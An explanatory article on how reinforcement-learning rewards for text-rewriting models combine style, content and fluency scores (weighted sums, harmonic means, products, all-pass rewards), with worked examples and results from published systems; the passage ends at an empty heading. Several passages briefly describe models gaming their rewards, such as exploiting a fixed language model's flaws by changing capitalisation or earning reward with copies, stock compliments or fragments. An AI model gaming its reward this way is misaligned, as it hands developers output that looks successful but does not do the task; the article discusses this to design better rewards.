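# Combining style, content and fluency scores into one reward for text-rewriting models: harmonic means, products and all-pass rewards

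## Rewriting models, their three scores and the training signal

Text style transfer means changing how a text is written while keeping its meaning, such as turning a casual message into a formal one or an insult into a civil objection. A rewriting model is a language model trained to do this. Researchers traditionally evaluate it on three dimensions: whether the style has shifted, whether the content is otherwise the same, and whether the result is fluent and grammatical (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025, *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*).

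A model can easily score high on two of the three measures while failing the third. An unchanged copy keeps the original's meaning and fluency but also its style. A stock compliment is polite and grammatical whatever the original was about, so it can lose all of the content. Rewrites like these, which score high in one or two respects and very low in another, are lopsided edits. A balanced edit has acceptable scores in every respect.

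The kind of rewrite a model learns to produce depends partly on how its scores are combined during training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its own attempts, and it needs one number per attempt. Developers therefore score each rewrite on style, content and fluency, then use a combining rule to turn these component scores into a single reward. The baseline rule is the weighted sum. The alternatives are the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score; the product of the scores; and the all-pass reward, which is 1 if every score reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise.

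### The shortage of examples

The obvious alternative to rewards is imitation, in which the model learns from many pairs of texts that mean the same thing in two styles. Such a collection is called a parallel corpus, and few exist. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Text Style Transfer*, describe an early one that matches about 30,000 Shakespearean sentences with modern translations, and they say researchers turned to other methods because such data is scarce. Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, still find parallel corpora for only a handful of domains: Shakespeare, formality, biblical prose, expert and lay medical text, and the removal of toxic language. People rarely write the same thing twice in different styles, so outside a few much-translated books, someone has to be paid to write the second version. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting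 of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, hired five native speakers to make 225 online arguments more appropriate, but those rewrites served only as a human baseline for the evaluation, and no pairs existed for training.

Researchers can create their own pairs of source texts and rewrites for training. Liu and Koehn translate stylised sentences into Chinese or German and back, which removes much of the style, and then train a model to restore it. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write the rewrites and kept only those that a style classifier put at the requested level, giving up on a source text after ten failures. They train on these pairs first and then use reinforcement learning, because they say imitation gives the model the basic skill but often misses subtle differences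 of style. The reinforcement learning stage needs source texts and a way to score rewrites, but no reference rewrites.

### How developers compute the three scores

Developers usually score style with a classifier trained on texts labelled by style. For a new text, it outputs the probability, from 0 to 1, that the text has the target style. Pauli and colleagues note that each new style needs its own labelled data, and that a classifier built to separate two styles does not measure how far a text has moved between them. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019) found that a model trained for a high score from a fixed classifier could still fail to write in the target style, so they kept retraining the classifier to tell the model's sentences from human ones.

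Most content scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words or sentences of similar meaning close together. Some compare the embedding of the whole source with that of the whole rewrite. Gu and colleagues instead match each token (a word or part of a word) in the rewrite to the most similar token in the source, then average the similarities. Other scores test how well a model can reconstruct the source from the rewrite, since success indicates that the content survived. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) trained two models together, one for each direction of the style change, and used the pair to compute both a style reward and a content reward.

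Metrics that measure similarity to the source penalise changes of style as well as changes of content, so the score falls as the style shifts further, and an exact copy gets the maximum. To see how much this bias matters, Pauli and colleagues built 500 test samples comparing rewrites that changed the style a lot but kept the content with rewrites that changed the style little but contained a factual error. Many similarity metrics showed no correlation with human judgement on these samples.

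Fluency scores come from a language model or a classifier. Gong and colleagues divided the log-probability that a language model assigned to a sentence by the sentence's length. This is a rough proxy, because Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, found only limited correlation between human fluency ratings and perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model (perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable). An acceptability classifier measures grammar more directly. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs on corrections that human editors had made to Wikipedia and similar texts. They used each correction as an example of improved fluency and its reversal as an example of damage. With added examples labelled by another language model,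 the classifier reached a precision of 0.88, so about one in eight of the edits it passed was faulty.

Suppose someone posts "Your plan is idiotic and will waste our money", and a model has to make it civil. Four attempts might get the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| | Rewrite | Style | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Your plan is idiotic and will waste our money" | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
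| B | "Thank you so much for your lovely plan!" | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| C | "Your plan has flaws and will waste our money" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | "Your plan is unwise waste our money" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A is the unchanged copy. B is thoroughly civil but drops the objection. C is the balanced edit a moderator would want. D makes the right kind of change but is missing two words, which makes it ungrammatical.

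### From scores to an update

A policy gradient is a training method that makes a model's sampled outputs more or less likely according to their reward. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, use its classic form, REINFORCE, and apply it token by token. For a whole rewrite it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(R(x,y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

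Here $x$ is the source text, $y$ is a rewrite sampled from the model, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that rewrite. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below.

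The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable and can come from a separate classifier, a word-matching formula or a human rater. This was a main reason Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, since earlier systems could train only on losses that were differentiable in the model's parameters.

Several recent systems use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict rewards. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same input, 64 of them in the original work on mathematics problems, and compares them with one another. The advantage of output $i$ is

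$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage is therefore how far the output's reward lies above or below the average, in units of that standard deviation. Every token of the output then receives this advantage as its multiplier. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model.

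Adding 0.2 to every reward in the group, or doubling them all, does not change the advantages. A combining rule therefore affects the model only through how it ranks rewrites of the same source and the relative gaps between their rewards.

The formula also shows why three scores have to become one number, because an update can make a given rewrite more likely or less likely, but not both. The copy's content score of 1.00 favours making it more likely, while its style score of 0.05 favours making it less likely. The scores can be combined at a later point than the reward. *GDPO* (2026) proposes a variant of GRPO that normalises each score separately within the group and then adds the results. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies this variant to models that turn music into programs, explains that when the scores are added first, one that varies a lot can dominate the advantage whatever its intended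 weight. The variant still produces a single advantage for each output.

### The weighted sum

The weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$R = w_s\,S + w_c\,C + w_f\,F$$

with $S$, $C$ and $F$ for style, content and fluency. With three equal weights that add up to 1, it is the plain average. Gong and colleagues used weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and Upadhyay and colleagues 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Both teams set them heuristically.

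The rule is still in use. The January 2026 model of Gu and colleagues rewrites text to a chosen intensity of style, such as one of four reading levels or one of five star ratings. Its PPO reward weights a sentence-level style score at 0.5, a score for typical vocabulary at 0.3 and content at 0.2, with no fluency term. The team set these weights by ranking the three scores in importance, without searching over alternatives. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, December 2025) trains a model to write stories in the manner of Jane Austen, Mark Twain and two other novelists, with weights of 0.6 for style, 0.3 for content and 0.1 for completeness. This task is related to rewriting but different, because the model starts from a plot outline and has no text to preserve. "Content" here means narrative quality as rated by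 another language model, and "completeness" means the right length and the required last line.

Adding the scores has two advantages. The sum is easy to check by hand, and any improvement in any score raises the reward, so a clumsy early attempt that is slightly more civil than the others earns slightly more. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the style score itself should rise gradually as the imitation improves, because a near-binary score gives a model little to learn from early in training.

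A weighted sum is also tunable, although small changes in the weights can have large effects. Ziegenbein and colleagues (2024) rewarded a weighted sum of appropriateness and similarity to the source, and trained the same model under several weightings. With equal weights, 83% of the test arguments went from inappropriate to appropriate according to a classifier, and similarity averaged 0.47. Raising the weight on similarity from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the share made appropriate to 37% and raised average similarity to 0.81. With no weight on similarity, the figures were 96% and 0.25. Exact copies would score 0% and 1.00, so the heavier weight on similarity brought the model much closer to copying.

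The difficulty is that in a sum a gain in one score can make up for any loss in another. The plain average does this to the four civil rewrites:

| | Plain average | Advantage in a group of all four | Advantage if C is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | 0.67 | −0.42 | +0.17 |
| B (compliment) | 0.71 | +0.09 | +1.13 |
| C (balanced) | 0.83 | +1.54 | – |
| D (broken grammar) | 0.60 | −1.20 | −1.30 |

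The balanced edit correctly ranks first, but the order below it is poor. The unchanged copy ranks above the attempt with broken grammar, and the update discourages that attempt nearly three times as strongly as the copy. The compliment scores just above the group's average, so training makes it slightly more likely. This group contains a good rewrite, but many groups early in training will not. In those groups, as the third column shows, the update reinforces the compliment strongly and the copy a little, and discourages only the attempt with broken grammar, which is the only real attempt at the task.

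Changing the weights can fix one problem but create another. Suppose style has a weight of 0.8 and content 0.2, as in Gu and colleagues' reward if their two style terms are combined. The copy drops to 0.24, well below D at 0.72. But the compliment, which discards the message, now gets the highest reward at 0.82, ahead of the balanced edit at 0.80.

The scores in that calculation are invented, and the model Gu and colleagues trained did not collapse in this way. It started from supervised training, and a penalty kept it close to that starting point. On restaurant reviews, its word overlap with the source rose during reinforcement learning, from 45.2 to 47.8 out of 100. On the reading-level task, the average distance from the target level fell by about a third, while overlap fell from 60.5 to 58.3. Gu and colleagues attribute that drop to the overlap measure, which counts legitimate vocabulary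 changes as losses. They may well be right, but they ran no experiment that varied the content weight of 0.2, so we don't know how much that weight helped preserve meaning.

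## The harmonic mean of style and content scores

In a weighted sum, the compliment's high scores for style and fluency make up for the content it lost. The harmonic mean allows much less of this. It is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

The harmonic mean of two scores is $2x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, and that of three is $3x_1x_2x_3/(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$. Taking reciprocals gives low scores more weight. A score of 1.00 adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals, a score of 0.50 adds 2, and a score of 0.05 adds 20, at which point the other scores hardly matter.

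The result always lies between the lowest score and $n$ times the lowest. Call the lowest score $m$. None of the reciprocals is larger than $1/m$, so their sum is at most $n/m$, and $H$ is at least $m$. The sum also includes $1/m$ itself plus other positive terms, so it is more than $1/m$, and $H$ is less than $nm$:

$$m \le H < nm$$

If an unchanged copy has a style score of 0.05, the harmonic mean of its style, content and fluency scores is below 0.15, even when the other two scores are perfect. The plain average of three scores is at least two-thirds whenever two of them are perfect.

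The formula is undefined if a score is exactly 0, so the harmonic mean is usually set to 0, the value it approaches. Higher also has to mean better for every score. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a harmonic mean to evaluate language models on safety and usefulness, after converting the rate of needless refusals into a rate of compliance.

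For the copy among the four civil rewrites, the sum of reciprocals is 20 + 1 + 1.05, and 3 divided by 22.05 is 0.14. The others follow in the same way:

| | Plain average | Harmonic mean | Advantage in a group of all four | Advantage if C is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | 0.67 | 0.14 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| B (compliment) | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.20 | +0.45 |
| C (balanced) | 0.83 | 0.83 | +1.45 | – |
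| D (broken grammar) | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.11 | +0.93 |

The balanced edit keeps its reward of 0.83 because its scores are nearly equal, while the other three get lower rewards than before. The copy drops to last place, and the attempt with broken grammar rises from last to second. In the group without a good rewrite, the update now favours that attempt most, whereas the plain average discouraged it. The update still favours the compliment in that group, though less than half as strongly as before, because its poor reward of 0.42 is above the group's average, which the copy lowers to 0.35.

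### Two early systems

Information retrieval researchers had long used this formula, under the name F-score, to combine precision (how many of the search results are relevant) with recall (how many of the relevant items the search found). Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation*, used it as a reward for rewriting negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa. Earlier systems often changed the sentiment but lost the subject. For example, one turned "Most boring show I've ever been" into "Great place is the best place in town".

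Their system has one module that deletes the emotional words from a review and another that writes sentiment back in. They trained the deleting module by policy gradient, since deletion is not differentiable. From each stripped review, the writing module produced one sentence with the original sentiment and one with the opposite. The reward for each sentence was the harmonic mean of a style score and a content score. The style score was a classifier's confidence that the sentence had the intended sentiment. The content score was BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text, which here was the source review.

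The deleting module's reward was the sum of the two harmonic means, so a good reconstruction of the original could make up for a poor reversal. Within each sentence, however, a high sentiment score could not make up for lost content.

Luo and colleagues used the same rule a year later in DualRL, the system with one model for each direction of the style change. They used it to reward the rewriting model itself. The style score again comes from a classifier, and the content score is the probability that the reverse model reconstructs the source from the rewrite. They also tried generating a reconstruction and scoring it with BLEU, but this performed poorly in early experiments.

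Neither reward includes fluency. DualRL's formula would give the attempt with broken grammar 0.78, almost as high as the balanced edit's 0.80. Luo and colleagues knew that a model might earn a high reward with unreadable text, and they addressed this through additional training instead of the reward. They had the reverse model rewrite a real sentence from the target style, then trained the forward model to recover the original, so that its training targets included human-written sentences. They did this after every step at first, and later as rarely as once every 100 steps.

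### The weight and the slopes

Both teams used the weighted form of the harmonic mean. With $R_c$ for the content score and $R_s$ for the style score, it is

$$R = \frac{(1+b^2)\,R_c\,R_s}{b^2 R_c + R_s}$$

Setting $b = 1$ gives the ordinary harmonic mean. Both teams set $b$ to 0.5. Taking reciprocals of both sides shows what the weight does:

$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{1}{1+b^2}\cdot\frac{1}{R_c} + \frac{b^2}{1+b^2}\cdot\frac{1}{R_s}$$

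With $b = 0.5$, the reciprocal of the content score has a weight of 0.8 and the reciprocal of the style score a weight of 0.2.

The partial derivatives give the gain in reward from a small gain in either score. By the quotient rule,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial R_c} = (1+b^2)\,\frac{R_s(b^2R_c+R_s) - b^2R_cR_s}{(b^2R_c+R_s)^2} = \frac{(1+b^2)\,R_s^2}{(b^2R_c+R_s)^2}$$

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial R_s} = (1+b^2)\,\frac{R_c(b^2R_c+R_s) - R_cR_s}{(b^2R_c+R_s)^2} = \frac{(1+b^2)\,b^2R_c^2}{(b^2R_c+R_s)^2}$$

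Dividing the first by the second leaves

$$\frac{\partial R/\partial R_c}{\partial R/\partial R_s} = \left(\frac{R_s}{b\,R_c}\right)^2$$

When the two scores are equal, the ratio of the content slope to the style slope is $1/b^2$. For $b = 0.5$, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, so content counts four times as much as style. The slopes are equal when the style score is half the content score. People who use F-scores usually describe $b = 0.5$ as making one score half as important as the other, which is easy to misread because the "half" refers to this point of equal slopes.

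Gu and colleagues' weighted sum also splits the weights 0.8 to 0.2, but in favour of style, and it trades style against content at a fixed rate. With the harmonic mean, that rate changes with the scores. For the unchanged copy (style 0.05, content 1.00), a small gain in style raises the combined score 100 times as much as the same gain in content. For the compliment (style 0.98, content 0.20), a small gain in content raises it 96 times as much as the same gain in style. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) relies on the same property outside training, when choosing among candidate texts by quality and diversity, so that improving the weaker of the two helps much more than improving the stronger.

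The slopes stay bounded even for very low scores. The content slope rises to $1+b^2$, or 1.25, as $R_c$ falls towards 0 with $R_s$ fixed, and the style slope rises to $(1+b^2)/b^2$, or 5, as $R_s$ falls towards 0 with $R_c$ fixed. So if a rewrite has excellent style and its content score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, its reward rises by only about 0.012.

The same two numbers also limit the reward, which is always below 1.25 times the content score and below 5 times the style score. A weight that favours content therefore also raises the reward for copies. On style and content alone, the copy earns 0.10 with $b = 1$ and 0.21 with $b = 0.5$, while the compliment falls from 0.33 to 0.24. Both remain far below the balanced edit at 0.80. DualRL probably favoured content more strongly than the value of $b$ alone would imply, because the probability of reconstructing a whole sentence is usually far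 smaller than a classifier's probability.

### What the two systems achieved

Luo and colleagues tested DualRL on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the task is to reverse the sentiment, and on GYAFC, a collection of informal and formal sentences from Yahoo Answers. They measured style accuracy with a classifier and content with BLEU against four human rewrites of each test sentence. The strongest baseline, UnsuperMT, treats style transfer as machine translation without paired data.

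| | Yelp: style accuracy | Yelp: BLEU | GYAFC: style accuracy | GYAFC: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsuperMT | 95.4 | 44.5 | 70.8 | 33.4 |
| Template baseline | 81.8 | 45.5 | 52.9 | 35.2 |
| DualRL | 85.6 | 55.2 | 71.1 | 41.9 |
| Human rewrites | 74.0 | 100.0 | 84.3 | 100.0 |

On Yelp, DualRL scored 9.8 points lower than UnsuperMT on style accuracy and 10.7 points higher on BLEU. On GYAFC, its BLEU was 8.5 points higher and its accuracy was about the same. The lower accuracy on Yelp is less serious than it looks, because the classifier accepted only 74.0% of the human rewrites. DualRL also had the higher harmonic mean of accuracy and BLEU, by 67.1 to 60.7 on Yelp and 52.7 to 45.4 on GYAFC, but it was trained to maximise a similar score. The geometric mean gave the same order.

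Xu and colleagues' system also gained mostly on content. On their own Yelp test, it scored 80.0 for style accuracy and 22.5 for BLEU against the source, while a baseline called CAAE scored 93.2 and 1.2. Human raters saw a smaller difference. On a ten-point scale, they gave the new system 5.08 for keeping the meaning and CAAE 3.87. For sentiment, they gave the new system 6.99 and CAAE 7.67.

Neither team trained the same model with a different combining rule, and their systems differ from the baselines in many other ways, so we can't credit these gains to the harmonic mean. Xu and colleagues credit the content gain mainly to deleting the emotional words and keeping the rest. DualRL was first trained to imitate the output of the template baseline in the table, which already had a higher BLEU than UnsuperMT on both datasets.

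Xu and colleagues ran the system with and without its reinforcement learning stage. On Yelp, pre-training alone gave a style accuracy of 70.6 and a BLEU of 17.0, and adding reinforcement learning raised them to 80.0 and 22.5. Both scores rose, as one would hope with this reward, but a product or a well-chosen weighted sum might also have raised both.

Reinforcement learning without pre-training gave an accuracy of 85.7 and a BLEU of 1.1, so a system trained on a harmonic mean still produced edits that scored high on style and very low on content. Putting those averages into the formula gives a reward of about 0.01, against 0.26 for the full system, so the harmonic mean did not overrate these edits. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the random initialisation of the two modules, which could hardly guide each other's training. A reward can only favour the better edits among those a model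 produces, and this model probably produced very few that balanced style and content. Pre-training did not guarantee balanced edits either. When Luo and colleagues ran Xu and colleagues' system on GYAFC, it reached a style accuracy of 79.5 with a BLEU of 2.0.

### Later use

Researchers who train rewriting models seem to have largely dropped the harmonic mean as a reward. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020) already used a weighted average, with weights chosen to balance style accuracy and content on a development set. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) trains prompts for style transfer on the plain sum of a style score and a content score. *AgentStealth* (2025) trains a model to remove clues to personal attributes from users' texts, using an equally weighted sum of privacy and utility. *GRASP* (2026), which addresses a similar task, also weights privacy and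 utility but sets a minimum level of utility, so that the model can't gain privacy by destroying the meaning. *AuthorMix* (2026), which imitates particular authors, trains on a geometric mean.

*Self-Harmony* (2025) trains a model on math problems without an answer key, and uses a harmonic mean to choose which of the model's own answers to treat as correct. Using the harmonic mean as the reward instead gave worse results on a standard test. Both versions used the harmonic mean, so the comparison doesn't show how a sum or a product would have done.

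In rewriting, the harmonic mean is still used to report results. In *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2025) report the harmonic mean of similarity to the source, strength of the change, and fluency for each system they test. Because lower perplexity is better, they turn it into a fluency score by taking 1 divided by its logarithm. Perplexities from 36 to 447 then become scores between about 28 and 16 out of 100. This makes fluency the lowest of the three scores for every system in their main comparison, and the harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lowest score. One baseline produced short, repetitive phrases that Zhang and colleagues call mostly irrelevant to the source, yet its harmonic mean on Yelp was 37.3, just below the 37.6 of their own basic method.

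## The product and the geometric mean

Multiplying the scores also keeps high scores from making up for a very low one. The product of $n$ scores is

$$P = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$$

and the geometric mean is its $n$-th root, $G = P^{1/n}$. Both are 0 if any score is 0. If every score is either 0 or 1, the product equals the all-pass reward, and with scores in between it is a softer version of it.

The product never exceeds the lowest score, because no score is above 1. The geometric mean is much less strict because it takes the root of the product. If a copy scores 0.05 on style and 1 on content and fluency, its product is 0.05, its harmonic mean 0.14 and its geometric mean 0.37.

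The slope of the product for one score is the product of the others:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} x_j = \frac{P}{x_i}$$

The unchanged copy among the four civil rewrites scores 0.05 for style, 1.00 for content and 0.95 for fluency. Its style slope is 1.00 × 0.95, or 0.95, and its content slope is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, so a small gain in style raises the product 20 times as much as the same gain in content. When two scores are very low, however, improving only one of them raises the product little. If style and content are both 0.10 and fluency is 0.95, doubling the style score raises the product only from 0.010 to 0.019.

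Adding up the effects of small changes in all the scores and dividing by $P$ gives

$$\frac{dP}{P} = \frac{dx_1}{x_1} + \frac{dx_2}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{dx_n}{x_n}$$

so a small percentage gain in one score cancels an equal percentage loss in another, whatever their levels. For larger changes the rule holds for ratios: doubling one score exactly makes up for halving another. A copy that raises its style score from 0.05 to 0.10 can lose half its content and earn the same reward as before. This is equally true of the geometric mean, which rises and falls with the product.

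To make style count for more in a product, a developer has to raise the style score to a higher power. Multiplying every style score by 2, which would work in a sum, would double every reward in a group and leave GRPO's advantages unchanged.

The product shrinks as the number of components grows, even if the rewrite does equally well on each one. Three scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.51 and six to 0.26, while the geometric mean is 0.8 in both cases. Scaling every reward down by the same factor doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but in plain REINFORCE smaller rewards mean smaller gradients.

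For the four civil rewrites, the two rules give:

| | Product | Geometric mean | Advantage, product | Advantage, geometric mean | Product, C missing | Geometric mean, C missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.99 | −1.30 | −1.40 | −1.41 |
| B (compliment) | 0.19 | 0.57 | −0.29 | −0.05 | +0.85 | +0.81 |
| C (balanced) | 0.58 | 0.83 | +1.67 | +1.51 | – | – |
| D (broken grammar) | 0.17 | 0.55 | −0.38 | −0.16 | +0.55 | +0.60 |

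Taking a root never changes the order, so both rules rank the rewrites C, B, D, A, but it does change the gaps between them. C's lead over B falls from 0.39 under the product to 0.26 under the geometric mean, while B's lead over A rises from 0.14 to 0.21. The product therefore puts more of the update into reinforcing the best rewrite, and less into discouraging the worst, than the geometric mean does.

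The product and the geometric mean both rank the compliment just above D, the attempt with broken grammar, while the harmonic mean ranked it below D (0.42 against 0.50). The compliment's content score is a quarter of D's, but its style score is 1.4 times as high and its fluency score 3.2 times as high. Multiplied together, these two advantages come to 4.4, slightly more than the fourfold disadvantage in content. The harmonic mean depends more on the lowest score, which is 0.20 for the compliment and 0.30 for D. In the group without a good rewrite, the product reinforces the compliment most, as the plain average did, but it also reinforces D and strongly discourages the copy.

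### The joint score

Rewriting researchers adopted the product largely to grade finished systems. A system can have respectable average scores without producing a single good rewrite, for instance by copying half its inputs and answering the rest with stock sentences in the target style. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) includes a similar baseline, which randomly either copies its input or retrieves a sentence in the target style. The paper's joint score multiplies style accuracy, similarity and fluency for each sentence, then averages the results over sentences.

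Suppose a system produced only two outputs, the copy and the compliment. Its average scores would be 0.515 for style, 0.60 for content and 0.95 for fluency, and the product of these averages is 0.29. Multiplying the three scores for each output first, then averaging the two products, gives 0.12.

Krishna and colleagues report a joint score of 45.5 out of 100 and a geometric mean of 76.3 for the same outputs from their own system, STRAP. Nearly all of that gap comes from taking the cube root, since the cube root of 0.455 is 0.77. Multiplying STRAP's three average scores gives 44.4, so averaging before multiplying hardly changed the result for a system whose sentences don't fail in such different ways.

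Their results also show percentage changes cancelling in a product. When they made STRAP's word choice more random, its style accuracy rose by 13%, from 67.7 to 76.8, but similarity fell by 13%, from 72.5 to 62.9, and fluency by 14%, from 90.4 to 77.4. The changes in style and similarity roughly cancelled, so the joint score fell by 16%, to 38.3, close to the drop in fluency.

*AMEND* (2026), which removes toxic language with several cooperating models, describes multiplying each text's scores together as standard practice. A model evaluated on a product can be trained on a different reward. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained with GRPO on a weighted sum of non-toxicity and similarity to the source, with no fluency term. They evaluated on a joint score that equals the rewrite's similarity score if it passes yes-or-no checks for both style and fluency, and 0 if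 it fails either.

On the English test set, an earlier model, DetoxLLM, passed the toxicity check 95% of the time but averaged only 59 out of 100 for similarity, for a joint score of 54.7. YOPO, which changes less, passed 82% of the time with a similarity of 89, and scored 62.6. The human rewrites scored 65.4, below the 67.8 of another model, ParaDetox, because the people who wrote them kept less of the original wording. A higher joint score therefore doesn't always mean a better rewrite, and training a model on this score would reward it for staying closer to the source than people do.

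The 2025 multilingual detoxification task, a competition covering 15 languages, also ranked systems by the average of style × similarity × fluency, as described in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025). The similarity factor is 0.4 times the output's similarity to the toxic source plus 0.6 times its similarity to a human rewrite, so a copy of the source no longer gets full marks automatically. The fluency score comes from xCOMET, a model built to judge translations. The 2024 task used chrF, which counts the character sequences an output shares with a human rewrite. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) found almost no correlation between chrF and human fluency ratings in five of nine languages, including English.

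Joint scores look low even for decent systems. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.92 for style and 0.79 for fluency, but a joint score of 0.61, which put the system in ninth place.

GemDetox ranked first in the automatic evaluation. Dang and D'Elia trained it by imitation on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, some of them machine-translated or written by the model itself. They used the joint score only after training, when the system sampled three rewrites of each input and kept the one that scored highest. Since this choice depends only on the ranking, the geometric mean would have picked the same rewrites. Dang and D'Elia list GRPO among their ideas for future work.

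The organisers later replaced the style and similarity scores with scores from a language model trained on human preferences. GemDetox then fell to third place, both on the languages with human-written training pairs and on those without. Dang and D'Elia suggest that the new model gave more weight to other aspects of style. Selecting outputs by the original score may also have given their system an advantage that it lost under the new scoring.

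### Keep it Simple

*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used a product of scores as the reward. Its model simplifies paragraphs of English news, so the reward measures simplicity instead of style. The model started from GPT-2, and the training itself used no paired examples. For each paragraph, the model writes eight versions, and the update compares each version's reward with the average of the eight. This is close to GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

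The reward multiplies these components:

| Component | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Simplicity: syntax | The reading level drops by a target amount, which depends on the level of the original |
| Simplicity: words | The inserted words are more common than the deleted ones, by a target amount |
| Fluency: language model | The rewrite is about as probable as the original, or more so |
| Fluency: discriminator | A classifier takes the rewrite for human writing |
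| Salience | A model that reads the rewrite can fill in blanks in the original |
| Brevity guardrail | 1 if the rewrite is 0.6 to 1.5 times as long as the original, otherwise 0 |
| Inaccuracy guardrail | 0 if the rewrite names a person, place or other entity that the original does not, otherwise 1 |

Laban and colleagues used the discriminator because a model can learn to exploit a fixed language model's flaws, for example by changing capitalisation. They kept retraining the discriminator on the simplifier's latest output.

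They chose the product to rule out trivial solutions that satisfy only some of the criteria, because it is "sensitive to the sharp decrease of a single component". The guardrails are the extreme case, since a single 0 makes the whole reward 0 however high the other scores are.

A guardrail must be set carefully for the same reason. Laban and colleagues set the length limits so that 98% of a collection of professional simplifications would pass. The check on names is cruder, and would give a reward of 0 to a writer who correctly replaces "La Paz" with "Bolivia" for readers who may not know the city. Laban and colleagues accept this because new names in machine-written text are mostly mistakes.

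Graded scores can also reduce the reward to 0. The word score is 0 when the inserted words are no more common than the deleted ones, which is the case in 9% of the same professional simplifications. These would get no reward even if their other scores were perfect.

Others have since proposed similar cut-offs. For detoxification, Protasov and colleagues suggest setting the style score to 0 whenever a rewrite is more toxic than its source, which also makes the joint score 0. In speech generation, *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if a transcript of the audio differs too much from the script, to prevent "expressive gibberish". Otherwise, the reward is the style score minus a penalty for errors, so a cut-off can be used without a product.

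The trained simplifier did well on most measures. On SARI, which compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in a human simplification, it scored 0.709, compared with 0.677 for the next best system. Laban and colleagues also had crowdworkers read news stories in one of five versions and answer questions until every answer was right. Readers of the model's versions took 143 seconds on average, 18% less than the 174 seconds for the originals. Part of the speed-up came from shorter texts, and after adjusting for length it was 6%, against 15% for the professional simplifications.

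The model's rewrites were weak on content. The salience model could recover 64% of the blanked-out words from them, compared with 75% from the professional rewrites. Multiplying the scores did not bring the content score up to the human level. A product allows this shortfall because an 18% gain in one score makes up for a 15% loss in another.

Laban and colleagues also trained three models, each with one component missing. The model trained without fluency wrote fragments such as "To mark. The space agency has. a stunning new panorama". It still beat the full model on SARI and scored 0.90 for salience, so the automatic measures did not reflect the problem. The model trained without simplicity made only 23% of paragraphs easier by one measure of reading level, against 72% for the full model. Laban and colleagues conclude that all three components are necessary.

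The salience result is harder to interpret because the model trained without that component dropped important facts in the published example, yet its average salience score was slightly higher than the full model's (0.70 versus 0.64). These comparisons test which scores belong in the reward, but none of the models trained on a sum or a harmonic mean of the same scores, so we can't tell whether multiplying them helped.

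### AuthorMix

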